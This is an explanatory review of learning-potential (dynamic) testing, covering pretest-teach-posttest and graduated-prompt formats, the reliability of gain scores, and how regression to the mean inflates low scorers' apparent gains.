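# Reliability and predictive validity of learning-potential gain scores

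## Testing before and after teaching

Two children can get the same score on an ordinary test but quite different scores after the same short lesson. Some psychologists take the second score as a sign of learning potential, the capacity to improve with help. Over several decades, they have developed tests in which an examiner tests a child, teaches the child, tests again, and records how the child responded. They have used these tests mostly with children whom ordinary tests may underrate, such as those from poor or immigrant families or in special education.

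The best-known example comes from a lecture by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, published in Russian in 1935. *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (Vygotsky, 2011) describes two ten-year-olds who were starting school. Both had a mental age of eight, meaning that each, working alone, could solve the problems a typical eight-year-old solves but no harder ones. Vygotsky then helped by demonstrating a method, asking leading questions, or starting a solution and letting the child finish it. With help, one child solved problems at the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only at the level of a nine-year-old. The numbers vary between tellings. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), both children had a mental age of seven, and help took one to nine and the other to seven and a half. The example is probably more an illustration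 than data.

Vygotsky took the difference between the two children to mean that they had never been intellectually equal and that their school careers would diverge. That may be right, but other explanations also fit. One child may have misunderstood the instructions on the first test, and the lesson cleared that up. That child may instead have had a bad morning at the first test, so the equal scores were an accident. Or the lesson may have happened to suit one child better than the other. Two scores per child are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

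### Static and dynamic tests

In an ordinary, or static, test, the test taker hears a short standard instruction, works alone and gets no feedback. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* (Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a snapshot of what a person has already learned. Help from the examiner would invalidate the measurement. A dynamic test includes help, as teaching, hints or feedback, and records how the test taker responds to it. *Dynamic Testing* (Grigorenko and Sternberg, 1998), a review of the early literature, defines the field as a collection of procedures intended to quantify the potential to learn along with the products and processes of learning.

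Much of this literature also uses the term dynamic assessment, often as a synonym for dynamic testing. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, argue that the two differ in purpose. In dynamic testing, researchers vary the conditions of a test, including the help they give, to learn how people differ in their response. Dynamic assessment aims to find out how to help a particular child. Elliott once travelled abroad to learn from a leading researcher, who demonstrated a sophisticated set of dynamic tests. When asked how the tests could support work with children, the researcher replied that this was a matter for educationalists.

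The distinction between dynamic testing and dynamic assessment matters because they need different evidence to justify them. A dynamic test needs accurate scores, and usually scores that predict something. A dynamic assessment could be worth doing without predicting anything, if it leads to teaching that works better than what the child would otherwise have had. Some practitioners reject prediction altogether. Elliott and colleagues quote the psychologist Carl Haywood, who wondered "what makes psychologists want to be fortune tellers" when the point should be to defeat a prediction of failure. Reliability and predictive validity are mainly questions about dynamic testing, although many of the papers that study them have "dynamic assessment" in their titles.

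### The two main formats

In one common format, the examiner gives a pretest, teaches, and gives a posttest. Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, used it with 54 children from low-income families in New England, many of whom would have been considered slow learners based on their IQ. The children took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which they pick the piece that completes a pattern. They then had one 45-minute group lesson on the kinds of pattern in the test. The lesson used different problems, and the children had to draw the missing piece before they saw the answer choices. The average score rose from 21.2 before the lesson to 25.1 after it.

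Some of the gain between the two tests may not come from the lesson, since people tend to do better on a test they have seen before. Hendriks and colleagues gave 40 adult psychiatric patients in the Netherlands ten analogy problems twice. Between the two rounds, one group worked through six more problems with hints, another worked through the same six without hints, and a third did nothing. The group given hints improved by an average of 3.57 problems, the group without hints by 2.60, and the group that did nothing by 2.18. The patients who had no training therefore gained about three-fifths as much as those given hints, and with groups this small, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

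The other main format is graduated prompts. When the test taker fails, the examiner gives increasingly explicit hints from a fixed series, one at a time, and counts how many it takes. Swanson and Howard (2005), in *Children with Reading Disabilities*, used a memory task in which the child hears rhyming words, such as "car, star, bar, far", and repeats them in order. If the child fails, the hints give the last word, then the first word, then the middle words, and finally the whole list. The examiner starts with the hint closest to the error. A child who says "car, bar, far" goes straight to the hint about the middle words, while a child who remembers only "car" starts with the first hint.

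*Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (Büchli, Beckmann and Troche, 2026) describes a computerized test with built-in teaching for Swiss fifth- and sixth-graders. The puzzles use shapes that rotate and move according to rules. A child who answers wrongly is sent to practice puzzles of similar complexity. If the child makes errors there, the computer first suggests trying again, then shows a short video about the particular mistake, then a video that explains every rule in the puzzle, and finally the solution. The score depends on the total number of steps the child takes. Two children with equal static scores can get very different scores on this test if one grasps a rule after a single prompt and the other needs the whole series.

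The formats also combine. The training that Hendriks and colleagues placed between pretest and posttest consisted of graduated prompts, so a single session could in principle yield both a gain and a count of hints. (In practice, a software fault gave six patients too many hints, and the researchers had to discard the counts.)

Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, traces the idea behind both formats to Alfred Binet, the pioneer of intelligence testing, who thought of intelligence as an ability to learn and doubted that his own test always captured a child's potential. Most later authors cite Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance. In Israel, Reuven Feuerstein developed the Learning Potential Assessment Device, in which the examiner adapts the help freely to the child.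 This yields rich observations, but Resing points out that without a protocol for the examiner, the reliability of the resulting change scores remains doubtful. Milton Budoff in the United States instead gave every pupil the same brief training and then sorted pupils into learners, nonlearners and high scorers. Jürgen Guthke in Germany built "learning tests", later on computers, with standard prompts inside the test. Joseph Campione and Ann Brown pioneered graduated prompts. The Feuerstein Institute (2023) lists several further systems, so "dynamic testing" refers to a family of methods with no standard version.

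### Several scores under one name

Suppose a girl gets 4 of 10 problems right on the pretest, needs nine hints during training, and gets 7 right on the posttest. Suppose also that children who start at 4 finish at 6 on average. Her session yields at least five different scores.

| Score | What it records | The girl's result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | Posttest minus pretest | 3 |
| Posttest score | The level she reached after help | 7 |
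| Residual gain | Posttest minus the score predicted from her pretest | 1 |
| Number of prompts | How much help she needed | 9 |
| Examiner's rating | A judgment of how readily she responded | For example, 4 on a 5-point scale |

A boy who goes from 8 to 9 with two hints may have a smaller raw gain than another child but a higher posttest score and less need for help. Which child has more learning potential depends on which of these scores is used to measure it, and researchers have used all three. Budoff and colleagues used the posttest score rather than the gain. In *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument*, Stefanelli, Zaghini and colleagues (2026) have Italian first-graders repeat difficult words. A child earns 4 points for an immediate success and fewer for each simplification needed, so the dynamic score combines unaided performance with need for help. They also describe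 rating scales on which a clinician judges the child's attention, motivation and self-regulation, and the effort it took to produce a change.

A "gain score" does not always measure improvement. Swanson and Howard use the term for the score a child reaches with hints, without subtracting the starting score. This choice can change which group appears to have more learning potential. On a task of remembering numbers within a sentence, skilled readers averaged 4.68 with hints and children with reading disabilities averaged 3.83, so the skilled readers had the higher "gain score". But the children with reading disabilities had started at only 1.50, so they had improved by 2.33, more than the skilled readers had. After the hints were removed, the skilled readers were again well ahead, averaging 3.70 while the children with reading disabilities fell back to 2.00.

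Gain scores can also disagree with other measures of learning potential within one group of people. *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* (2026) reports a reading test that 23 learners of English took at two levels of difficulty. Prompts raised the average score from 45 to 47 on the easier level and from 30 to 41 on the harder one, which suggests far more potential on the harder level. The record of prompts suggests the opposite, because the learners came to need less explicit help as they worked through the easier level and more explicit help on the harder one.

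Elliott and colleagues list learning ability, cognitive modifiability, trainability, intellectual change potential and learning potential among the terms that authors treat as interchangeable names for what these scores measure. If the terms mean different things, each construct needs its own evidence, and evidence that one dynamic test works is only weak evidence that another does. Elliott and colleagues conclude that researchers can validate a particular test for a particular purpose and population, but not dynamic testing in general.

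### What a good score would have to do

In test theory, a person's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent tests. A boy who would average 12 out of 16 on dozens of similar puzzle sets has a true score of 12. Measurement error is the difference between the true score and the score on one occasion, so if he gets 14 through lucky guesses, the error is two points. Reliability is the share of the variation in test takers' scores that comes from differences in their true scores. If a test has a reliability of 0.8, about a fifth of the variation in its scores is measurement error.

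Researchers often estimate reliability by giving a test twice and correlating the results. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When Büchli and colleagues gave their puzzles in static form twice, two weeks apart, the correlation was 0.71. This method assumes that true scores don't change between the two occasions, but the teaching in a dynamic test is meant to change them. In the study by Hendriks and colleagues, pretest and posttest correlated at 0.88 in the group that only practised and at 0.61 in the group that had training. The lower correlation might mean that training changed who was good at the task, which dynamic tests are designed to detect, or that the scores were noisier. The groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason the two correlations differed.

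A criterion is the later outcome that a tester wants to predict. Budoff and colleagues used a test on batteries, bulbs and circuits, given after a seven-week course on electricity. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the criterion. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, cite a study in which general ability at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with educational attainment at 16. Büchli and colleagues compared their scores with grades from the previous school year, so they make no claim about future grades.

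Incremental validity is how much a score improves a prediction already made from other scores. If a school has its pupils' IQ scores, a count of hints has incremental validity only if adding it improves the prediction. A count that correlates with later grades as strongly as IQ does may still add nothing, because it may be measuring the same ability. For a test that screens children for a learning difficulty, Elliott and colleagues describe the improvement as catching more of the children who have the difficulty without wrongly flagging more of those who do not.

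The puzzle of the two children raises two questions, whether a gain score measures improvement accurately enough to rank people by it, and whether it predicts anything that the first score does not. Vygotsky answered yes to the second. He reported that children with similar zones of proximal development progressed more alike at school than children with similar IQs did, but he gave no figures. The later correlation of 0.81 suggests that ordinary tests are hard to improve on, and in October 2026 Frey and Niileksela still treated it as an open question whether dynamic tests provide more information than static scores.

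The second question also depends on what happens to the child after the test. Elliott and colleagues imagine a girl who is struggling at school and scores low on ordinary tests, but whose dynamic test indicates a good deal of untapped potential. If her school keeps teaching her as before, she will probably keep struggling, and the forecast will be wrong even if the test measured her potential correctly.

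## When the difference between two scores is unreliable

A gain score contains the measurement errors of two tests. Suppose a girl's true score rises from 14 to 18 after a lesson. If careless slips lower her pretest score to 12 and lucky guesses raise her posttest score to 20, her gain appears to be 8, twice the true gain. The errors could also have cancelled, but across many children, gains contain more error than either test does. True differences between children are also smaller in gains than in test scores, because subtraction removes the ability each child brought to both tests.

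### Deriving the reliability of a gain

Since an observed score is a true score plus an error, an observed gain is the true gain, plus the posttest error, minus the pretest error. Its reliability is the variance of the true gains divided by the variance of the observed gains. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average.)

Let sx and sy be the standard deviations of the pretest and posttest, rxx and ryy their reliabilities, and rxy the correlation between them. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For the observed gains, this comes to:

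sx² + sy² − 2·sx·sy·rxy

For the true gains, each variance shrinks to its reliable share, sx²·rxx or sy²·ryy. The covariance stays the same, because errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true scores add nothing to it. Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the general formula:

(sx²·rxx + sy²·ryy − 2·sx·sy·rxy) / (sx² + sy² − 2·sx·sy·rxy)

If the two tests have equal standard deviations, these cancel and leave (rxx + ryy − 2·rxy) / (2 − 2·rxy). If the tests also have the same reliability, r, the formula reduces to:

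(r − rxy) / (1 − rxy)

As the correlation between the two tests rises towards r, the reliability of each test, the reliability of the gain falls to zero. If both tests have the same spread of scores, a high correlation means that the children kept nearly the same order and distances from one another. They therefore gained similar amounts, so most of the variation in their observed gains is error.

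### A 30-item example

Suppose a group of children take a 30-item test before and after a lesson. Both times, the standard deviation is 5 items and the reliability is 0.80, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70. The reliability of the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Two-thirds of the variance in the gains is measurement error, compared with a fifth of the variance in scores on either test.

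Each test has an error variance of 25 × 0.20, or 5, so the gain has an error variance of 10 and a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 items. About 95% of observed gains will fall within 6.2 items of the true gain, so a child whose true gain is 4 could easily show anything from a loss of 2 to a gain of 10. When two children are compared, both gains contain error, so they would have to differ by almost 9 items before chance became an unlikely explanation.

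Gain scores become more reliable as the tests get longer, but only slowly. If the tests before and after the lesson each had 60 items of the same quality, the reliability of the gain would be 0.50. Raising it to 0.80 would take 240 items on each test.

The table below keeps the 30-item test and varies only the correlation between pretest and posttest.

| Correlation of pretest and posttest | Standard deviation of true gains (items) | Standard error of one gain (items) | Reliability of the gain |
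|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

The amount of error in a child's gain is the same in every row. The reliability falls because the children's true gains become more alike.

The reliability of a gain therefore depends heavily on the correlation between the two scores, which small studies estimate badly. Among the patients whom Hendriks and colleagues trained, this correlation was 0.61. If the test's reliability was 0.88, which was the correlation in the group that only practised, and the two scores had equal spreads, the trained patients' gains had a reliability of about 0.69. But in a larger sample, the correlation could well have been 0.80, and the reliability would then be only 0.40.

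### The dispute over gain scores

In the best-known attack on gain scores, *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) objected that a raw gain depends systematically on random error, since bad luck on the pretest inflates it. They derived better estimates of true gain, which use the pretest, the posttest and any other information about the person. But they advised against using even these for most purposes, concluding that gain scores are "rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted or ...".

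Cronbach and Furby's alternative to gain scores depended on what the researcher wanted to know. To compare two ways of teaching, a researcher could randomly assign pupils to them and compare posttest scores, adjusted for the pretest. To find fast learners, it made more sense to look for people who scored higher on the posttest than predicted from everything known about them beforehand. Even then, Cronbach and Furby warned, it is very hard to rule out luck as the cause of an unexpectedly large gain.

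They also questioned using a gain to measure learning ability, as many dynamic tests do. Subtracting the whole pretest score from the posttest score is only one way to combine the two. The posttest score minus half the pretest score might be more closely related to other signs of learning ability, and the best weight can only be determined from data.

Several psychometricians defended gain scores in the 1980s, including Zimmerman and Williams (1982) and Rogosa and Willett (1983). In *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), Williams and Zimmerman argued that textbooks had made gain scores look worse than they need be. The textbooks printed tables of gain reliabilities calculated from the short formulas, which hold only if pretest and posttest have equal spreads. When the two tests are equally reliable, equal spreads give the lowest possible gain reliability for a given correlation between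 the tests.

Equal spreads are also often unrealistic. Pupils who are new to a subject may all score near the bottom of the pretest, and teaching then spreads their scores out. Williams and Zimmerman add that some researchers convert both tests to standard scores before subtracting. This makes the spreads equal even when the original ones were very different.

Suppose the pretest has a standard deviation of 2.5 and a reliability of 0.60, the posttest has a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.90, and the two correlate at 0.40. The true gains have a variance of 3.75 + 22.5 − 10, or 16.25, and the observed gains have a variance of 6.25 + 25 − 10, or 21.25. The reliability of the gain is the ratio of the two, 0.76, which is higher than the pretest's. With equal standard deviations and the same reliabilities and correlation, it would be 0.58, so the lower correlation accounts for more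 of the improvement over the first example than the unequal standard deviations do.

When the pretest has a narrow spread, however, subtracting it changes people's order very little, and the gain is almost the same measure as the posttest. In the favourable case, the gain correlates with the posttest at 0.87. One of the highest reliabilities that Williams and Zimmerman calculate, 0.89, is for a pretest with a tenth of the posttest's spread. With such a pretest, a tester could rank people about as well by the posttest alone.

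Williams and Zimmerman accept that many gain scores are unreliable. They claim only that the algebra does not guarantee this, and that each test needs its own evidence. They also point out that few researchers had estimated the reliability of actual gains. Both sides had mostly assumed values for the spreads and correlations, and their answers depended largely on the values they chose.

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, concedes that difference scores can be reliable when both tests are reliable and people's true changes vary enough, but argues that good evaluations tend to create the opposite conditions. They use stable tests, close together in time, on people who change only modestly. This is a reasonable worry about dynamic tests, which often give the pretest and posttest within an hour or so. But Mohiyeddini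 presents the equal-spread formula as the general formula for difference scores, a practice Williams and Zimmerman objected to thirty years earlier. A more useful complaint is that most published evaluations based on difference scores report neither the reliabilities of the two tests nor the correlation between them, so readers cannot calculate the reliability of the gain.

### Linked errors

The formula also requires that the errors on the two tests be unrelated, and often they aren't. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" if they share conditions, such as the same sitting or observer. A headache might make a child miss two items on the pretest and two on the posttest. Both scores are then too low, but the gain is correct.

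When errors are linked in this way, the usual formula makes gains look less reliable than they are. If the errors on the two tests in the 30-item example correlate at 0.25, part of the 0.70 correlation between the tests comes from these shared errors. The children's true scores are therefore less closely correlated than the formula implies, and their true gains vary more. Their observed gains also contain less error, with a standard error of 2.7 items instead of 3.2. The reliability of the gain is 0.50, compared with 0.33 from the formula.

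Links between two measurements can also make their difference less reliable. Cronbach and Furby give the example of measuring reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, where a reader who goes faster may understand less. The errors in the two scores then have opposite signs, so subtracting one score from the other adds the sizes of the errors.

Dynamic tests with a pretest and posttest in one session probably benefit from linked errors, since a headache that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the gain. But the headache may also make the child learn less from the lesson. Subtraction doesn't correct for that, and on another day the same child might gain twice as much. To find out how stable gains are, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure with new problems and a new lesson, and see whether the same children gain most.

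### Precise gains with zero reliability

Suppose a lesson raises everyone's true score by exactly 4 items, and the tests are precise enough that the standard error of a gain is only half an item. Nearly all the observed gains will lie between 3 and 5, so they accurately measure how much each person improved. But the reliability of the gain is zero, because people's true gains are identical and all the variation in their observed gains comes from measurement error.

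The psychologist Linda Collins raised this problem in a comment on the 1996 paper, asking why anyone should care about the reliability of gains if it doesn't measure their precision. Williams and Zimmerman largely agreed in their reply, *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, and added that ordinary tests have the same problem. If six people all have a true score of 100 and the test measures each of them almost perfectly, its reliability in that group is still zero. They noted that with no error at all, reliability is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

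Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, uses "absolute reliability" for the amount of error in a measurement and "relative reliability" for the share of the variation that reflects true differences. The standard error measures absolute reliability, and the reliability coefficient measures relative reliability. The same amount of error can matter much more among people who are alike than among people who differ widely. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, note that some authors consider the standard error more informative for practical purposes.

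A reliability coefficient describes how a test performs in a particular group of people. If a school gives a dynamic test only to pupils who have already scored low on other tests, their true gains may vary less than those of pupils in general. The reliability published for a broad sample would then be too high for that school, even if the test measures each child just as accurately.

### Measuring the average gain of a group

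A test whose gain scores are too unreliable to rank individuals can still show clearly that a group improved. In the 30-item example, the observed gains have a standard deviation of 3.9 items, so the average gain of 100 children has a standard error of 0.39 items. An average gain of 4 items would therefore be accurate to within about 0.8 items, although each child's gain is accurate only to within 6.2.

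The average gain can even be less precise when reliability is higher. If all the children truly gained the same amount, the reliability of the gain would be zero and the standard error of the average would fall to 0.32. If pretest and posttest correlated at only 0.40, the reliability would be 0.67 and the standard error would rise to 0.55. This happens because true differences between children's gains, which a tester needs in order to rank them, also increase the standard error of the average.

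Under certain conditions, a statistical test on difference scores is most likely to detect an effect when the reliability of those scores is zero. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, called this a paradox for the measurement of change. It holds when measurement error stays fixed and only the variation in true differences between people shrinks. Reducing the error improves both the ranking of individuals and the estimate of the average. Krajcsi explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variation to error, while the power to detect an average effect depends on their sum, so neither can be worked out from the other.

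A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word names a different colour. This effect is easy to demonstrate in a small sample, but individual people's scores are often unreliable. Such tasks became popular partly because they affect nearly everyone in the same way, and this similarity makes them poor at telling people apart. Dynamic tests may have the same problem when a lesson helps every child by a similar amount. The lesson is good teaching, but the children's gains differ too little to distinguish between them reliably.

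Mohiyeddini accepts difference scores for measuring how much a group has changed, but only if pretest and posttest scores have a low correlation. That condition makes sense for ranking individuals, but not for estimating a group's average gain, which becomes more precise as the correlation rises.

Ranking groups by their average gains, unlike estimating one group's average, requires true differences between the groups. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*, analysed results from a statewide programme with 1,517 students, 89 teachers and 32 school districts. Their method estimates how strongly pretest and posttest errors are related instead of assuming they are unrelated. Gains were most reliable for ranking individual students and least reliable for ranking districts. Averaging reduces the error in a district's score, but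 districts may differ less from one another than students do. Leaving teachers or students out of the analysis made the district scores look more reliable than they were.

### How much do learning rates vary?

Whether gain scores can rank people depends on how much their true gains differ, which can only be learned from data. In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported an "astonishing regularity" in how fast students learn. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students who used tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. Their statistical model estimates each student's starting level and learning rate, which is the improvement with each further attempt at a skill.

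*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes results in which students' starting levels varied a great deal and their learning rates varied much less. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. For learning rate, the equivalent figures were about 8 and 7 attempts. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger concludes that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. The finding applies to favourable conditions, in which students actively answer questions and get immediate feedback.

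Other studies have found the same pattern. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) applied the model to over 15,000 students on six topics in MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by the researchers' employer, Carnegie Learning. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to 7,161 users of the researchers' company's study app, which generates its own exercises. In the second study, the number of attempts needed varied from about 3 to 12 with starting knowledge, but only from 7 to 8 with learning rate. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) reports nearly parallel learning curves in general chemistry, so students who started behind learned about as fast as the rest.

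How similar learning rates look depends partly on the comparison. Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that they are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests. In Koedinger's data, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about a fifth of the typical learning rate. That is small next to the differences in starting knowledge, but it could add up over years of schooling. The gap also varies with the material, from about 4% to 26% of the average rate across the six topics Simpson and colleagues studied.

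A more serious objection is that the estimated learning rates depend on which practice attempts go into the model. Some students made a handful of attempts at a skill and others made hundreds. Learning tends to be fast at first and then level off, so a student's estimated rate depends partly on how long the student practised. Many programs also let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave less data. Lee and colleagues refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where they could make the comparison, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread of starting knowledge barely changed.

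The refit does not prove that students learn at very different rates. Lee and colleagues say that neither version is the true one and that the question remains open. The replications do not settle it either, because they used much the same model on the same kind of data.

Skycak's other objection matters more for dynamic testing. Students in these programs have usually had some instruction before they start practising. If one student learns more than another from that instruction, the model counts the difference as starting knowledge, and the two may still get the same learning rate. A dynamic test with a lesson between pretest and posttest mainly measures how much people learn from instruction. Students who improve at similar rates with practice could still differ widely in how much they learn from a lesson.

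Differences in learning speed also depend on whether learning is measured per attempt or per hour. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020) reports on 36 people who took an online Python course. The fastest got through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest, and faster learners also tended to write more accurate programs afterwards. This is consistent with the finding about practice attempts, because two students who improve equally with each attempt will learn at different speeds per hour if one makes more attempts per hour.

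The most direct test is to measure the same people's learning rate several times and see whether the same ones learn fastest each time. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments that did this for implicit learning of movement sequences, using equivalent versions of one task. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better at it than others. People did differ consistently in processing speed and working memory on the same task, so a generally noisy task can't explain the result. The result may not apply to learning-potential tests, however, because picking up a movement pattern through practice is very different from following an explanation of how to solve a puzzle.

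These estimates give a rough idea of how reliable a gain score would be. When Lee and colleagues fitted the model to all the attempts, the standard deviation of learning rates was a little over a quarter of the average rate. Suppose a lesson raises scores on the 30-item test by 4 items on average, about as much as Budoff's lesson raised scores on Raven's matrices, and that true gains vary in the same proportion. The standard deviation of true gains would then be about 1.1 items, and the reliability of the gain would be about 0.11. If learning rates varied twice as much, the standard deviation would be 2.2 items and the reliability 0.33, as in the original example. Even then, two-thirds of the variation in gains would be measurement error, unless people differ more in how they respond to a lesson than in how they respond to practice.

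## Regression to the mean and large gains by low scorers

A gain score is the posttest score minus the pretest score, so any error in the pretest score affects the gain. A child who loses 3 items to careless slips on the pretest will, on average, appear to gain 3 items by the posttest even if they learned nothing from the lesson.

Children with very low pretest scores have usually had some bad luck. Suppose the average score on the 30-item pretest is 15. Few children have a true score as low as 5, but many more have a true score of 7 or 8 and could score 5 on a bad day. The test has a reliability of 0.80, so children who score 5, which is 10 items below the average, have true scores that average only 8 items below it. If they took an equivalent test the next day, they would average 7. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scorers to score nearer the average on a second measurement.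 It happens at the top too, so children who score 25 would average 23 the next day.

### The negative correlation between pretest and gain

In the 30-item example, the pretest and posttest each have a standard deviation of 5 and correlate at 0.70. The covariance of the pretest with the gain is the covariance of the two tests minus the variance of the pretest, or 17.5 − 25 = −7.5. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations of the pretest (5) and the gain (3.9) gives a correlation of −0.39. Children who start low therefore tend to show larger gains.

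Some of this tendency is real, because it also appears in true scores. Their pretest variance is 20 instead of 25, so the covariance between pretest and gain is −2.5 and the correlation is −0.25.

Dividing the covariance by the pretest variance gives the slope of gain on pretest score. For observed scores the slope is −7.5 / 25 = −0.3, so a child who scores 10 items below the average on the pretest will typically gain 3 items more than average. Two of those items are regression to the mean, because the child's true score was probably only 8 items below the average. The third is a real difference in gain, because true gains rise by 2.5 / 20 = 0.125 items for each item that a true score lies below the average, and 8 × 0.125 = 1.

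The table shows the same split for other starting scores, if the lesson raises scores by 4 items on average.

| Pretest score | Average true gain | Added by pretest error | Average observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | +2.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Children who start at 5 appear to learn seven times as much as children who start at 25, but their true gains average 5 and 3. (If the posttest is too easy, a ceiling can shrink the high scorers' gains further.)

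Cronbach and Furby point out that high scorers may gain more because they understand new material better. But they may also have already mastered some valuable technique, which leaves low scorers with more to gain from learning it. Cronbach and Furby suspected that both effects were at work, which would explain why several studies had found almost no correlation between children's mental age and its later growth.

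Pretest error can reverse the apparent relationship between starting level and gain. In the earlier example with a narrow pretest, the pretest had a standard deviation of 2.5 and a reliability of 0.60, and the posttest had a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.90. If the two tests correlate at 0.40, true starting level correlates with true gain at +0.16, so the children who knew more at the start learned slightly more. But the observed correlation between pretest and gain is −0.11, and a researcher who ignored the pretest error would conclude that the lesson helped the weaker children most.

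### Programmes that select low scorers

Suppose a school gives the 30-item test to 1,000 children, picks the 100 with the lowest scores, gives them a worthless lesson and tests them again. On the first test, these 100 children will average about 8.8 items below the school's average. About a fifth of that gap was bad luck, so their average score will rise by about 1.8 items. The standard error of this average rise is only about 0.3 items, so the rise will be statistically significant. The ten children who improve most will gain about 7 items on average, and the school might present them as examples of hidden potential.

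Something similar can happen when researchers test everyone and then analyse the low scorers separately. *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing*, a letter to a journal editor, criticizes Blumer and Beck's (2019) study of undergraduate laboratory courses. Blumer and Beck divided students into quarters by pretest score, looked at how much each quarter improved at designing experiments, and suggested that the courses might particularly help less-prepared students. The letter simulates 10,000 sets of scores in which nobody learns anything and the two tests correlate at about 0.6. On average, the lowest quarter's scores rise considerably and the highest quarter's fall considerably. Blumer and Beck had tested each quarter's change against zero, when they should have tested it against the change that regression alone would produce.

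The letter also suggests comparing the spread of pretest and posttest scores. If the weakest students truly catch up, posttest scores may be less spread out. Blumer and Beck had found similar spreads on the two tests. This comparison is useful evidence, but it can miss a modest amount of catching up. In the 30-item example, the spread is the same on both tests even though the lowest scorers truly gain somewhat more than the rest.

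Regression has much less effect on a group's average gain if the group wasn't selected by its pretest score. Budoff and colleagues describe an earlier study of 188 Spanish-speaking children whose average score on Raven's matrices rose from the 25th percentile for their age to the 67th after training. Being Spanish-speaking doesn't imply bad luck on the pretest, so regression is a poor explanation for the rise, although practice may account for part of it. Regression could still affect which of the 188 children seemed to improve most.

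A school can therefore avoid much of the problem by selecting children with one test and measuring their gains with others. If it picks children with low IQ scores and then gives them the 30-item pretest, the bad luck that helped to select them mostly affected their IQ scores, which are not used to calculate the gain. The problem returns if the school uses the selection test as the pretest.

### Sorting people into learners and nonlearners

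A widely used successor to Budoff's division of pupils into high scorers, learners and nonlearners (also called gainers and nongainers) is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and works out the rule from hearing "right" or "wrong". After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. In the dynamic version, the examiner gives 64 cards as a pretest, then explains the rules and comments on each match, and finally gives another 64 cards as a posttest.

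Watzke, Brieger and colleagues (2008), in *A Longitudinal Study of Learning Potential and Rehabilitation Outcome in Schizophrenia*, used this test with 41 patients in a German work-rehabilitation programme. Patients who got at least 43 cards right both times counted as high scorers, because they had little room to improve. Patients who improved by at least 15 cards counted as learners, and nearly everyone else counted as a nonlearner. There were 18 high scorers, 16 learners and 7 nonlearners, and nobody fell into a fourth category for patients who got worse by at least 15 cards.

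The training almost certainly helped. Measurement error alone should have made about as many patients worse by 15 cards as better by 15. In *Validity of the dynamic Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for assessing learning potential*, Boosman, Visser-Meily and colleagues (2014) gave the test repeatedly, without training, to 28 Dutch patients with brain injuries. One improved by that much and one declined by that much. Among 63 patients who had the training, 27 improved enough to count as learners and none declined by that much.

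Even when the lesson works, the categories can misclassify individual patients, because one lucky or unlucky card can move a patient from one category to another. Under the rules that Watzke and colleagues used, a patient who goes from 42 cards to 56 is a nonlearner, because the gain is only 14. A patient who goes from 20 to 35 is a learner, and one who gets 43 both times is a high scorer.

Regression also affects what the categories mean. Some people are classed as learners because their pretest score understated their ability. Budoff and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which special-class pupils who improved on a learning-potential test after training went on to learn more about electricity than pupils who did not improve. The training may have revealed an ability to learn, but some of the improvers may have been stronger pupils who did badly on the first test.

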